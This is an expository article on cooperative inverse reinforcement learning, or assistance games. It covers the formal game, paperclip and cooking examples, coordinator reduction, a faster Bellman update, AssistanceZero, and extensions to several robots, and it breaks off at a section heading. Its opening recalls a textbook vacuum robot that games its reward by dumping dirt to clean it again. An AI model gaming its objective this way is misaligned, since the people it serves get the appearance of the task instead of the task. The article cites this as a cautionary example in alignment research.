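# Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning with several robots or a partially informed human

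## The basic game and the two assumptions to be relaxed

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a mathematical model of a person and a machine working towards an objective that only the person knows. It comes from AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people want. The basic version has one human and one robot ("robot" here means any artificial agent, with or without a body). Both receive the same reward. The human knows from the start what earns it, but the robot does not, so the robot has to infer what she wants from her actions while also helping her. Many researchers now call the same model an assistance game.

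Most AI systems instead maximize an objective that a designer writes down. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, calls this the standard model and considers it a mistake, because people can rarely state their objectives completely and correctly outside puzzles and board games. An old textbook example is a vacuum robot that earns a reward each time it cleans, and does best by dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again. In Russell's alternative, the machine pursues the human's objective while remaining uncertain what it is, and treats her choices, requests and even inaction as evidence about it.

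Inverse reinforcement learning already offered a way to use such evidence. It looks for a reward that would explain observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and looks for behaviour that collects it. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) identified two problems with using this method unchanged. The first, which is easy to fix, is that a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning and adopts the reward it infers ends up pursuing coffee for itself. The second, which is harder to fix, is that the method assumes the person acts as efficiently as if she were alone, and making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach it. Someone who wanted the robot to learn would explain the steps and show it where the spare supplies are.

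Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning makes the human a player in the game. *AssistanceZero* (2025) traces assistance games to this work and to earlier work by Fern and colleagues on "hidden-goal MDPs", where a helper serves a person whose goal it cannot observe. Fern's group modelled the person as part of the environment, so the person in their model has no reason to teach the helper the goal.

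### How the game works

Formally, a CIRL game is a tuple, an ordered list of ingredients:

M = ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the basic game with a human and a robot who make office supplies. The pair (2,0) stands for two paperclips and no staples.

| Ingredient | Meaning | In the office-supplies game |
|---|---|---|
| S | The possible states of the world, which both players see | The stock of paperclips and staples, and the round number |
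| Aᴴ, Aᴿ | The actions open to the human and to the robot | Human: (2,0), (1,1) or (0,2). Robot: (90,0), (50,50) or (0,90) |
| T | The probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions | New items join the stock |
| Θ | The possible values of the reward parameter θ, of which only the human sees the true one | Every number from 0 to 1 |
| R | The reward for a state and a pair of actions, given θ; the same for both players | θ per paperclip, 1−θ per staple |
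| P₀ | The prior: how probable each starting state and each θ is | θ is uniform on [0,1] |
| γ | The discount factor, from 0 to 1: how much a reward one step later counts | 1, so that both rounds count equally |

Play begins with a random draw of the starting state and θ from P₀. Only the human sees θ, but both players know P₀. At each step, both see the current state and choose their actions at the same time. They receive the same reward R, which depends on the state, their actions and θ, and each sees the other's action. T then produces the next state, and the process repeats.

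The robot cannot infer θ from its rewards, because in the formal definition its choices can depend on past states and actions but not on rewards. It therefore has to learn θ from the human's behaviour.

The order of moves varies between papers. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) has the human move first in each step, so that the robot can respond to her action at once. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) reduces the game to a single exchange in which the human sees θ and acts, the assistant sees her action and responds, and both collect the reward. This exchange is repeated many times, θ may change between rounds, and the assistant does observe the reward after each round. The short form makes it easy to see a tension present in every CIRL game. The human's action both earns reward and gives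 the robot information about θ, but the action that earns the most reward may reveal little about θ.

### Beliefs, policies and partial observation

A belief is a probability distribution over whatever a player cannot observe. The robot starts with the prior and updates it by Bayes' rule, multiplying the probability of each θ by the probability of the human's action given that θ, then rescaling so that the total is 1. If the human makes two staples exactly when θ is below 1/3, a robot that sees two staples has a belief uniform on [0, 1/3), with mean 1/6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that once the robot acts alone and will get no more evidence, it does best to act as though the mean of its belief were the true θ.

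A policy is a rule that turns what a player has observed into an action, and a joint policy contains one policy for each player. For example, the human makes whichever item she values more, and the robot makes more of the same. An optimal joint policy has the highest expected reward, averaged over the prior. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe it as the best the pair can do if they coordinate perfectly before the human sees θ.

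A best response is a policy that gives the highest reward when the partner's policy is fixed. If a friend always brings the wine, the best response is to bring the food. In an optimal joint policy, each player's part is a best response to the other's, because otherwise one player could raise the shared reward by switching policies. But two policies can be best responses to each other without being optimal together. If two friends each expect the other to go to the worse of two cafés, each does best by going there, even though both would be better off meeting at the other café.

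CIRL is related to two more models. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) has one decision-maker who acts over time without seeing the full state, such as a doctor who treats a disease she knows only through its symptoms. Her policy maps her past observations to the next treatment. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013; first presented in 2000) extended this model to the decentralized POMDP, or Dec-POMDP, in which several decision-makers have one common reward and separate observations. In the paper's example, two robots push a box, and each has access only to its own sensors between messages.

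The difference is whose history a decision can use. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) defines the solution of a Dec-POMDP as a set of local policies, each of which depends only on that agent's own history of actions and observations. The doctor can use everything anyone in her problem has seen, but the left-hand robot cannot act on a slip that only the right-hand robot felt. A planner must therefore choose the two robots' policies together, in advance, to account for every combination of observations they might make separately.

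A CIRL game is a Dec-POMDP in which the human sees everything the robot sees, and θ as well. This asymmetry allows Hadfield-Menell and colleagues to turn the game into an ordinary POMDP.

### Paperclips and staples

The office-supplies game has two rounds. The human makes two items in the first round while the robot watches, and the robot makes its batch alone in the second. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the game to prove that a human who demonstrates what she likes best can be playing suboptimally. They report the thresholds 41/92 and 51/92, which follow from the rewards in the table alone.

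A literal human acts as if no robot were learning from her. Two paperclips earn her 2θ, two staples earn her 2(1−θ), and one of each earns her 1. She therefore makes two paperclips when θ is above 1/2 and two staples when it is below. She makes one of each only when θ = 1/2, where all three options earn the same.

The robot chooses the batch with the highest expected value given its belief about θ. After the human makes two paperclips, that belief is uniform between 1/2 and 1, with mean 3/4. Ninety paperclips then have an expected value of 90 × 3/4 = 67.5, against 50 for the mixed batch and 22.5 for ninety staples, so the robot makes paperclips. By the same calculation, it makes ninety staples after the human makes two staples. If the human made one of each, the robot would learn that θ = 1/2 and make the mixed batch, which is worth 50, while ninety of either item is worth 45.

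Now let the human respond to that robot. Her choice fixes both batches, so she compares three totals:

- two paperclips, then ninety more: 2θ + 90θ = 92θ
- one of each, then fifty of each: 1 + 50 = 51
- two staples, then ninety more: 92(1−θ)

Making only paperclips is better than the mixed option when 92θ > 51, that is, when θ is above 51/92 (about 0.554). Making only staples is better than the mixed option when 92(1−θ) > 51, that is, when θ is below 41/92 (about 0.446). Between the two thresholds, she should make one of each. A human who follows this rule is pedagogic, meaning that she chooses her actions partly to teach the robot.

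Her change of policy gives the robot no reason to change its own. If she chooses one of each, the robot's belief is centred on 1/2, so the mixed batch is still best. If she chooses two paperclips, the mean of its belief is now about 0.78, so ninety paperclips are still best. The two policies are therefore best responses to each other, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues identify this pair as the optimal equilibrium of the game.

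When θ = 0.49, the literal human makes two staples and earns 1.02, and the robot adds ninety staples worth 45.9, for a total of 46.92. The pedagogic human makes one paperclip and one staple. She gives up 0.02 in the first round, but the robot then makes fifty of each, for a total of 51.

Averaging over the uniform prior (again a derivation) gives:

- literal human: 2 × ∫ 92θ dθ from 1/2 to 1 = 69
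- pedagogic human: 2 × ∫ 92θ dθ from 51/92 to 1, plus 51 × 10/92 ≈ 69.27

A gain of 0.27 in 69 is tiny, and all of it comes from the band between the thresholds, which holds about 11 per cent of the possible values of θ. Inside the band, teaching adds 2.5 on average and close to 5 near the middle. If the robot knew θ, the pair would average about 69.28, so the pedagogic human recovers nearly all of what the pair loses because the robot doesn't know θ. The literal human has the same three actions but almost never uses the middle one, so the robot mostly has to guess θ from two signals instead of three.

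Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a larger case, in which a human steered a robot around a grid whose squares had different values and the robot then navigated on its own from a random start. Over 500 randomly drawn reward functions, the robot came closer to the reward it could have earned with full knowledge when the human approximated the best response than when the human gave an expert demonstration. The expert went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the map. The approximate best response took the robot through both areas of high reward. Because the humans were simulated, the result suggests how people could usefully teach a robot but doesn't show whether they teach this way.

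Literal reading can cost far more than it does with paperclips. Lazarski and Fisac have a human and a robot build one of two shapes from blocks. At a certain point shape A needs a block at the side, while shape B can continue with a block at the side or on top. A literal human who wants B picks either with probability 1/2. Let b be the probability the robot gives to A beforehand. When the human places a block at the side, Bayes' rule raises it to

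b / (b + (1−b)/2) = 2b / (1+b).

If b was below 1/3, the result is still below 1/2, and the robot still builds B. No move by a human who wants A can then stop it, however rational the robot takes her to be. This problem disappears if people who want B put their block on top and the robot expects them to, because only people who want A would then put a block at the side. Lazarski and Fisac prove that, for a certain class of games, one round of best responses starting from the literal human is enough to reach an optimal pair of policies.

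### One robot, one fully informed human

The calculations above assumed a single robot that saw every item the human made. They also assumed a fully informed human, who knew θ exactly and could see the whole state of the world. Russell's list of possible generalizations of the model includes games with several robots and games with humans who do not know their own preferences.

A household may need more than one robot. Suppose one robot cooks and another does the shopping. The woman they serve pushes away a dish because it has coriander in it. The cooking robot sees this while the shopping robot is at the market, buying more coriander. Both robots are trying to earn the same reward, and the human's signal was clear, but it reached only one of them. The formal game would need a separate action set and policy for each robot, instead of the single action set Aᴿ and single robot policy, and each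 policy would draw on that robot's own observations.

The assumption that the human is fully informed fails just as readily. Someone moving to a new city might ask a robot to find her a flat. She knows her budget, but not how much street noise she can tolerate, because she has never lived on a busy road. She also cannot see the damp behind the wallpaper, which the robot's sensor detects. Part of the reward parameter is therefore unknown to her as well as to the robot, and part of the state is visible only to the robot. If she asks for the flat above the tram stop, the robot should not conclude that noise hardly matters to her. Her request is still informative, but it depends on what she knows as well as what she wants.

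With either change, everyone in the game still works for the same reward. This is no longer true when several humans have different rewards. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that maximizes the sum of everyone's rewards while each person pursues her own. A person may then gain by misreporting her preferences, for instance by exaggerating a dislike. Gibbard's theorem, a result about voting, implies that no general procedure can rule this out unless it lets one person decide or allows only two outcomes.

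## Why one robot and a fully informed human make the game solvable

Planning for two players with different information is usually much harder than planning for one. The general problem, the Dec-POMDP, is NEXP-complete, and general methods for solving it take doubly exponential time. A CIRL game is easier because θ is the only information the players don't share, which let Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016) turn the game into a POMDP with a single decision-maker. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) used the human's full knowledge to solve that POMDP with far less computation.

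### The coordinator

The single decision-maker is an imaginary planner called the coordinator, an idea from control theory. In *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012) studied teams of controllers that share only some of their observations.

Their first example has two controllers. Each sees one shared bit (a 0 or a 1) and one private bit, then chooses between two actions. A policy assigns an action to each of the four combinations of bits, so each controller has 2⁴ = 16 policies and the team has 16 × 16 = 256 pairs of policies to compare.

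A coordinator that sees only the shared bit could not name the best actions, because they may depend on the private bits. But it could give each controller a decision rule, such as "do the first action if your private bit is 0 and the second if it is 1". There are four such rules per controller, so the coordinator compares 4 × 4 = 16 pairs when the shared bit is 0 and another 16 when it is 1. These 32 comparisons find the same optimum as the 256, because the rules chosen for one value of the shared bit don't affect the result when it has the other value.

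The team doesn't have to build the coordinator, because each controller also sees the shared information and can work out which rule the coordinator would issue. Nayyar and colleagues prove that every joint policy corresponds to a coordinator strategy with the same expected cost, and that every coordinator strategy corresponds to a joint policy in the same way. They also prove that when the team acts over many steps, the coordinator faces an ordinary POMDP. Its hidden state consists of the state of the world and each controller's private information, and its actions are the decision rules.

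A cooking game from Malik and colleagues shows how this applies to CIRL. A human and a robot make a meal from bread, meat and tomatoes. A sandwich takes two units of bread and one of meat, and a soup takes one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes. In each round, each player adds one unit of an ingredient or does nothing. Both earn 1 if they make the meal the human wants and 0 otherwise. Only the human knows which meal she wants, and she cannot tell the robot directly.

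One round of the coordinator's problem goes as follows:

1. The coordinator sees the ingredients prepared so far and has a belief about which meal the human wants.
2. It gives the human a decision rule, for example "bread if you want a sandwich, tomatoes if you want soup". It gives the robot a plain action, for example "meat", because the robot has no private information for a rule to use.
3. The human applies the rule to the true θ, and both players act.
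4. The coordinator sees both actions and updates its belief.

The hidden state in this problem is the pair (s, θ). Once the coordinator has chosen a rule and an action, s and θ determine the human's action, the reward and the probabilities of the next state. There are therefore |S|·|Θ| hidden states. For example, 100 possible stocks of ingredients and 4 recipes give 400 hidden states.

In a general Dec-POMDP, the hidden state must also include each player's private history, because the decision rules take that history as input. A player who privately receives one of three signals in each round has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible histories after ten rounds. In a CIRL game, the human receives all her private information at the start, so a game with four possible recipes still has only four possibilities to track, however long it lasts.

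### Why the robot's belief is enough

In every POMDP, the belief about the hidden state is a sufficient statistic, meaning that a decision-maker can use it in place of the full history without losing any expected reward. The coordinator can see s, so it only needs a belief about θ. It also sees exactly what the robot sees, so its belief about θ is the same as the robot's. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's belief, except that the human's policy also uses θ.

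The belief is easy to update because the coordinator knows which rule it issued. If the rule is δ and the human takes action a, only the values of θ for which δ(θ) = a remain possible. Suppose there are four equally likely recipes and the rule assigns bread to two of them. When the human adds bread, the probability of each of those two rises from 1/4 to 1/2. If the rule had assigned bread to all four, the belief would not have changed.

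The human needs to know the robot's belief as well. If the robot is already nearly certain that she wants soup, she has little reason to use a round to teach it. She can calculate its belief because she knows the prior and the rules, and has seen everything the robot has seen. Lazarski and Fisac therefore write the human's policy as a function of the state, θ and the robot's belief.

### The cost that remains

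The coordinator has few hidden states to consider but a great many actions. Each of its actions combines a decision rule for the human with an action for the robot. A rule assigns one of |Aᴴ| actions to each θ, so the number of combinations is

|Aᴴ|^|Θ| · |Aᴿ|.

With 3 actions for each player and 4 recipes, there are 3⁴ = 81 rules and 81 × 3 = 243 combinations. A fifth recipe raises the number of combinations to 729.

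The number of plans grows much faster. A conditional plan specifies an action for now and a plan for the rest of the game after each possible next observation. With one round left, the coordinator has 243 plans. With two rounds left, it has 243 choices for the current round and can follow each of the human's 3 possible actions with any of the 243 one-round plans. By the formula above, that gives 243 × 243³, or about 3.5 billion plans. A solver can discard plans that are never the best, but it still has to handle a huge number.

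### Computing the human's action instead of searching for it

Malik and colleagues removed the need to search over every decision rule the human might follow. She knows θ and, in the optimal solution, also knows how the robot will respond to each of her actions, so a planner can calculate her best action.

The method they adapted is value iteration, which starts from the last round and works backwards, so the planner has already evaluated the robot's later options when it evaluates the current action. A plan for the robot is a pair σ = (aᴿ, v), where aᴿ is the robot's current action and v(aᴴ) is the plan it will follow next if the human does aᴴ. Every plan has a table of values α(s, θ), the expected reward from following it when the state is s and the reward parameter is θ.

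For each θ, the planner can now calculate the future value of each human action:

Q(s, θ, aᴴ, σ) = Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) · α_v(aᴴ)(s′, θ)

In words, it looks at each state the two actions could lead to, takes the value of the robot's continuation from there, and averages. The standard method would do this for every rule δ, average over the belief b, and keep the best rule. But a rule can assign an action to soup without affecting the action it assigns to a sandwich. The best rule is therefore the one that makes the best choice for each θ separately:

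max_δ Σ_θ b(θ) · Q(s, θ, δ(θ), σ) = Σ_θ b(θ) · max_aᴴ Q(s, θ, aᴴ, σ)

A Bellman update is the step of value iteration that computes the value of a plan from the values of its continuations. The modified version, with rewards that depend on the state and θ, is

α_σ(s, θ) = R(s, θ) + γ · max_aᴴ Q(s, θ, aᴴ, σ).

The choices for different θ can be separated only because the robot's plan σ is held fixed. Suppose people who want soup switch from adding tomatoes to adding bread. A robot that reinterpreted bread after this switch would respond to it differently, which would affect people who add bread because they want a sandwich. Under a fixed σ, adding bread leads to the same continuation whoever does it. The planner finds the human's best reply to each plan before comparing the plans, so it never discards the optimal pair of plan and reply.

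In one example from the cooking game, two rounds remain and nothing has been prepared. The robot plans to add meat this round. Next round, it will add tomatoes if the human has just added tomatoes, and bread otherwise. The table gives the reward the pair can reach after each first action, derived here ignoring discounting.

| Human's first action | She wants soup | She wants a sandwich |
|---|---|---|
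| Tomatoes | 1 | 0 |
| Bread | 0 | 1 |
| Meat | 0 | 0 |
| Nothing | 0 | 1 |

The standard method would evaluate 4² = 16 rules for the human. The modified method calculates these eight numbers and takes the highest in each column. If she wants soup, she should add tomatoes, and if she wants a sandwich, she can add bread or do nothing. In the solution that Malik and colleagues describe, she does nothing. This would waste a turn if she were cooking alone, but here the robot can infer from it that she doesn't want soup.

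Malik and colleagues prove that the modified update still finds an optimal policy and cuts the time and memory for one step of value iteration by a factor of |Aᴴ|^|Θ|. The planner now searches over the robot's actions alone, which reduces the 243 combinations to 3.

The update also works for a human who makes mistakes. The planner can average over her actions, weighting each by the probability that she chooses it, instead of taking the maximum. These probabilities must be known and depend only on the Q-values. In a common model called Boltzmann rationality, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(βQ), so better actions are more likely and a high β means few mistakes.

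### The cooking experiments

Malik and colleagues compared the two updates on versions of the cooking game with different numbers of recipes and ingredients. At the start, the robot assigned every recipe the same probability. The first experiment used exact value iteration and two ingredients, which gives each player three actions. The action counts in the table are calculated from the formula, and the times are in seconds.

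| Recipes | Actions, standard | Actions, modified | Time, standard | Time, modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 | 3 | 4.4 | 0.071 |
| 3 | 81 | 3 | 394.5 | 0.111 |
| 4 | 243 | 3 | out of memory | 0.158 |
| 5 | 729 | 3 | out of memory | 0.219 |
| 6 | 2,187 | 3 | out of memory | 0.307 |

At three recipes, the modified method was about 3,500 times as fast as the standard one. From four recipes on, the standard method used up the computer's 16 GB of memory and failed. Going from two recipes to three had made it 89 times slower, so a newer machine would change the times but would not handle many more recipes. Extra ingredients made the problem harder for both methods than extra recipes did, because they add actions for the robot as well. With three ingredients, the standard method had not finished after two hours, while the modified one took five seconds.

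The modification also improved approximate solvers, including point-based value iteration, which evaluates plans only at a sample of beliefs. Given an hour on a game with five ingredients, the standard version found a policy with a value of 0, while the modified version reached the maximum of 0.9025.

Because larger games were now solvable, Malik and colleagues could compare optimal CIRL pairs with pairs of a literal human and a robot using ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. In games with three ingredients, the optimal CIRL pair always made the right meal, while the literal human and their robot failed up to half the time. A literal human who wants soup may start with an ingredient that a sandwich also needs, and the robot then has to guess.

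A further test paired both kinds of human with robots that expected one or the other, and some of the humans made random mistakes. Averaged over all the robots, pedagogic humans got the right meal more than 90 per cent of the time. Literal humans got it about 70 per cent of the time, or about 40 per cent when they made mistakes. Most of the benefit in this game came from the human's choice of actions, and the robot's expectations mattered less. A robot that expected an error-free literal human still made the right meal every time when an error-free pedagogic human taught it.

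All these humans were simulated. In a pilot study, 12 people played two-round games with both kinds of robot. CIRL robots did better with five recipes, but there was no clear difference with two, three or four. Ten of the 12 people preferred the CIRL robot. However, the researchers told participants which robot was a "student" that expected teaching, and ten of the participants had a technical background. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether people would teach a robot without being told that it expects teaching.

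### From six recipes to 10⁴⁰⁰ houses

Exact methods need a separate value for every θ, so they can't be used when Θ is very large. *AssistanceZero* (2025) tackled a game in which an assistant helps a person build a house from blocks in Minecraft. Only the person can see the blueprint. The building area has 1,100 positions, each holding one of ten block types, including air, and there are an estimated 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goal houses. The pair earns 1 for each correct change to a block and loses 1 for each wrong one.

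The researchers fixed a model of the human and trained the assistant to respond to it as well as possible, rather than looking for an optimal pair of policies. This makes the human part of the environment, so the assistant faces a POMDP. They first tried proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement learning method that adjusts a policy by trial and error. The assistant built none of the house, and the best of several modified versions built about 7 per cent. The researchers think that the reward was too noisy and that the assistant learned to do almost nothing because most blocks it placed early in training were wrong.

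Their own method builds on AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself and searching ahead. They trained a neural network to make four predictions from the history of play:

- which action the assistant should take
- how much reward is still to come
- which block belongs at each position in the finished house
- what the human will do next

The third prediction replaces the robot's exact belief. It gives probabilities for the ten block types at each position, so the network doesn't have to list whole houses. The assistant uses the predictions to simulate possible futures and choose its actions. It built about 27 per cent of the house and cut the simulated human's building actions from 200 to 158.

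The human model for the final assistant combined search with imitation of real players, learned from 18 recorded games by five people. In a study, 16 participants each built the same house alone, with the final assistant, with an expert human helper, and with an assistant trained to imitate that helper. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the expert's helpfulness at 4.0, the final assistant's at 3.1 and the imitator's at 1.7. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with the final assistant than alone. The study is much better evidence than the cooking pilot that assistance games can produce useful assistants. It does not show that the assistant and the participants were close to an optimal pair, because a best response to one model of the human can be far from the best that two players could do together.

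*AssistanceZero* also simplifies the theory by assuming that the human's policy depends only on the state and θ. It cites Hadfield-Menell and colleagues for the claim that some optimal human policy has this form. But in their result the policy can also depend on the robot's belief, and the difference can matter.

The human's best action can depend on the robot's belief as well as on the state and θ. Suppose a woman can tell a robot, with a little effort, whether she wants curry or soup, and the robot then cooks one portion in round two and another in round three. There is a 50% chance that a noisy fan is on in round one, which makes speaking too much trouble. If the fan is off, she should speak at once and keep quiet in round two. If it is on, she should wait and speak in round two. The fan is always off by round two, so the state is then the same in both cases, even if it includes the round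 number. A policy based on the state and θ alone would make her either repeat herself or stay silent when she hasn't yet told the robot what she wants. She can tell the two cases apart by the robot's belief (a derivation).

The experiments relied less on this assumption than the formal definition does. The researchers found that a model with a memory of earlier play predicted real players better than one that used only the current state, and they used the former.

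### How hard the game remains

Lazarski and Fisac consider planning over beliefs too slow for a robot to do while it is working, even with the modified update. Their method assumes that the robot's uncertainty will last only one more step. It plans everything after that as if both players knew θ, which makes the rest of the game an ordinary planning problem. This is exact in games where the human can reveal her goal with a single action, but an approximation in games where she needs several.

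Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give a more general limit for the repeated single exchange they study. Over many rounds, their polynomial-time algorithms earn an average reward of at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of what the best fixed joint policy would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. This limit applies even when one planner chooses both policies.

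The modified Bellman update helps to explain where this difficulty comes from. Once the assistant's response to each human action is fixed, finding the human's best action is easy. But the planner still has to choose those responses from |Aᴿ|^|Aᴴ| possible combinations, which is 27 when each side has three actions and ten billion when each has ten. Each response may suit some values of θ and fail others, so the planner needs a small set of responses that together work for many values. Adding a response helps less when the set already contains a good one for most values of θ. This property, called submodularity, makes 63 per cent achievable. A CIRL game with one robot and a fully informed human is therefore much easier to solve than a general Dec-POMDP, but some games can still be too large to solve exactly.

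### What each step assumes

The first four rows of the table below cover the coordinator reduction, and the last three cover the modified Bellman update.

| Step | What it assumes | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| One coordinator plans for both players | They share one reward and follow a plan agreed in advance | People with different rewards, or a human who doesn't follow the plan |
| The robot receives an action instead of a rule | The robot has seen nothing that the human hasn't | A private sensor, or a second robot with observations of its own |
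| The hidden state is (s, θ) | The human's only private information is θ, which she receives once | A human who learns what she wants during play |
| The robot's belief replaces the history | Both players know the prior and the rules, and neither loses shared information | Different priors, or a robot that forgets |
| Calculate the value of each human action | The human knows the state, θ and how the robot will respond | A state she can't fully see, or a robot whose plan she doesn't know |
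| Choose the best action separately for each θ | She can tell every θ apart | A human who has only a signal about θ |
| Treat that choice as what she will do | She chooses the best action, or makes mistakes that follow a known function of the Q-values | Habits unrelated to the Q-values, or a wrong model of her mistakes |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the agreed plan infeasible in practice, because nobody can program the human to follow her half of it. If she follows some other rule, the robot will misinterpret her actions and form a wrong belief, even though its calculations are correct. The researchers suggest that the optimal pair of policies could still help train people to be better teachers.

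Memory matters because the coordinator updates its old belief with each new observation without going back to the full record. Nayyar and colleagues point out that this update fails if shared information can be lost. For example, a robot that restarts overnight and forgets yesterday's signals no longer has the belief that the human calculates for it.

The modified update can also overestimate what a partially informed human can achieve. Suppose she will enjoy either soup or stew, with equal probability, but doesn't know which. One action leads to soup and the other to stew, and only the right meal gives a reward of 1. The update uses the right action for each θ, so it values the plan at 1. But she doesn't know θ and has to choose the same way in both cases, so her expected reward is only 1/2.

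## Several robots that see the same things

The household's cooking robot and shopping robot ran into trouble because only one of them saw the woman push her dish away. Suppose instead that each robot immediately receives whatever the other sees, and that both follow one plan agreed in advance. They are then pooled robots, and a planner can treat them as one robot with two bodies. The same is true of any number of robots, so the coordinator reduction and the modified Bellman update still work, but each extra robot multiplies the number of actions the planner has to consider.

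### Many bodies, one robot

The argument for this is a derivation, but its main step is an established result about teams. Amato and Oliehoek (2014), in *Scalable Planning and Learning for Multiagent POMDPs*, describe teams whose members share every observation, through communication free of noise, cost and delay. Following earlier work by Pynadath and Tambe, they treat such a team as a single controller that chooses everyone's action. In CIRL the human also has private knowledge of θ, so the result covers only the robots' side of the game. The full argument has four steps:

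1. Each robot's policy turns the shared history into an action for that robot. Side by side, n such policies turn the shared history into a list of n actions, which is a policy for one robot with n bodies.
2. Any policy for the one robot also splits into n separate policies. Each robot works out the whole list and carries out its own entry.
3. The next state and the reward depend only on the actions, so both versions earn the same expected reward.
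4. The game is now a CIRL game with one robot, whose actions are all the combinations of the individual robots' actions. The theorem of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues applies, and the coordinator faces |S|·|Θ| hidden states.

The robots also share one belief about θ, so the human has to track only one belief. She knows how the whole group will respond to each of her actions, which lets a planner calculate her best action for each θ as before. The number of world states may rise because the state now includes every robot's position, but all the players can see those positions.

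The robots need the agreed plan as well as the shared view. Two robots with the same belief may both reach for the only broom. If either could sweep equally well, they can't tell from what they see which one should, so the plan has to specify one.

The human must also see what the robots share with each other. If they pool camera images that she can't see, they still act as one robot, but that robot has private information. The coordinator would then have to give it a decision rule instead of an action.

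### The price of another robot

If each of n robots has |Aᴿ| actions, the group has |Aᴿ|ⁿ joint actions. Four robots with three actions each have 3⁴ = 81 joint actions. With four recipes, the human has 81 decision rules, and the standard method pairs every joint action with every rule, which makes 81 × 81 = 6,561 combinations. The modified update leaves only the 81 joint actions.

The table gives this count for other numbers of robots. The last column shows the number of plans that the modified update may have to evaluate with two rounds left. Each plan consists of one joint action now and another after each of the human's three possible actions.

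| Robots | Combinations, standard | Joint actions, modified | Two-round plans, modified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 243 | 3 | 81 |
| 2 | 729 | 9 | 6,561 |
| 4 | 6,561 | 81 | about 43 million |
| 10 | about 4.8 million | 59,049 | about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ |

The modified update therefore does not reduce the computation that extra robots add. An exact solver that easily handles six recipes with one robot could still fail with four robots and two recipes.

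Adding robots to a CIRL game increases the number of possible joint observations much less than the number of joint actions. In the teams that Amato and Oliehoek study, each agent has its own sensor, so the possible joint observations multiply too, from 16 with four agents to 1,024 with ten in one of their problems. Pooled robots in a CIRL game all see the same state and the same human, who has only three actions with which to tell them something about θ, however many robots there are.

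### Planning for neighbours

Each robot often affects only a few of the other robots. For example, a robot that vacuums upstairs rarely gets in the way of one that loads the dishwasher. Factored methods use this to avoid comparing every joint action.

Amato and Oliehoek built their method on partially observable Monte Carlo planning (POMCP). POMCP draws a possible hidden state from the current belief, simulates the game from that state, and records the average reward that follows each action. It must try every joint action at least a few times, which takes far too long when there are 59,049 of them.

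Their method, factored-value POMCP (FV-POMCP), keeps averages for small groups of agents instead. In one test problem, firefighters stand in a row with burning houses between them, and each chooses which house to spray. The fire at a house between two firefighters depends mainly on what those two do. Ten firefighters with three actions each form nine neighbouring pairs, and each pair has nine combinations of actions. The planner therefore keeps 81 averages at each point in its search rather than 59,049.

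It then looks for the joint action with the highest sum of pair averages. To do this, it finds the first firefighter's best action for each action the second might take. It can then drop the first firefighter from the problem and repeat the step with the second and third. The amount of computation grows with the number of neighbours who must be considered together, rather than exponentially with the size of the team.

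Averaging over pairs makes the estimates less accurate, because each pair's average measures the reward of the whole team, including the effects of everyone outside the pair. If the third firefighter usually went left in the simulations whenever the second did, the average for the first pair partly reflects the third firefighter's choice. Amato and Oliehoek prove that the method still finds the best joint action when the groups don't overlap and the simulations choose each group's actions independently. If groups overlap, the loss stays small as long as their influence on each other is weak enough. They could not prove a bound for the complete algorithm, because it doesn't choose the groups' actions independently.

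One version of FV-POMCP also splits up the history, so that each pair's averages depend only on what that pair did and saw. This version needs few simulations, but its estimates may never converge. With four firefighters, it quickly found a good plan but then stopped improving, and ordinary POMCP eventually did better. With ten, ordinary POMCP was only slightly better than random choice, while both factored versions did much better. In a problem where sensors track a moving target, splitting the history led to poor plans because the groups lost information about where the target had been.

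*Factored Online Planning in Many-Agent POMDPs* (Galesloot, Simão and colleagues, 2023) later raised the number of firefighters from 10 to 64. Part of the improvement is in how the belief is updated. POMCP keeps a simulated state only if it produced exactly the observation the team made, and with many sensors almost none do. Their method keeps all the simulated states and gives more weight to those that make the team's observation more probable.

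None of these tests included a human with a hidden reward parameter, but Malik and colleagues tried FV-POMCP on their cooking game, with one human and one robot as the agents. With four ingredients and four recipes, it earned an average of 0.51 after 30,000 simulations, compared with 0.43 for ordinary POMCP and 0.63 for POMCP with the modified update. The margins of error overlap, but with six or seven ingredients and two recipes, only the modified version solved the game within that many simulations. FV-POMCP had little to factor with a single robot, so the result doesn't show which method would do better with ten robots.

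A CIRL game also links robots that never affect each other physically, because they learn from the same human. Suppose one robot cooks and another tends the lawn. The woman they both serve wants either soup or a sandwich, and either a watered or a dry lawn, with all four combinations equally likely. She has time to press one of two buttons. The right meal is worth 3 and the right treatment of the lawn is worth 1, but a light sprinkle is worth 0.8 whether she wants the lawn watered or dry.

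If each robot's plan treats the buttons as being about its own task, the human presses the one that gets her the right meal. The lawn is then right only half the time, for an average of 3.5. If the robots agree that the buttons are about the meal, the lawn robot sprinkles lightly and the average is 3.8 (a derivation). A factored planner would therefore have to include the human in every group of robots, even when the robots work in different places.

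### Teaching many robots at once

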